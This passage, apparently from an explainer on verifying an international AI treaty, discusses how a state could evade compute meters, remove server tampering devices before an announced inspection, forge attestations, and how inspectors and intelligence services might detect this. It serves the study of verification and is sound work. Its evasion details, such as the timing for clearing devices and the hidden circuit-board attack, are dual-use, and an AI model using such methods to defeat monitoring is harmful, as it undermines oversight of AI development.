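If staff are even slightly willing to talk, a state that slows down to evade the meters greatly increases the risk that one of them will expose it. If it has frightened nearly all of them into silence, waiting adds little risk. The calculation also treats the 60 decisions as independent, but the same threat may silence everyone.

**Intelligence services** would learn little from satellite pictures, because the building is declared and would look the same as before. They would need an intercepted message, a source among the staff, or signs that someone was using a model that no declared work could have produced.

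Inspectors would have to open the right servers in time. If a quarter of the servers contain a tampering device, opening 10 at random without warning gives about a 94 per cent chance of finding one. With 24 hours' notice, the state could remove all the devices first, since six technicians taking five minutes per device would need less than nine hours. Cameras inside the hall would make removing them much harder, provided the state couldn't fake the pictures.

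Outside testers may help inspectors even if they never visit the inspected site. If a paid laboratory had already found an attack that uses a small circuit board under a memory module, inspectors would know to check that part of the server. Otherwise, they might open the right machine and overlook the board.

The first sign would probably be ambiguous, such as a high power reading. Under the draft treaty, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could then examine more records, interview more staff from that hall, and ask for permission to look directly at the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. That would stop the training in this data centre before anyone had worked out how the engineers forged the attestations,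 but an innocent state would also lose the use of its chips.
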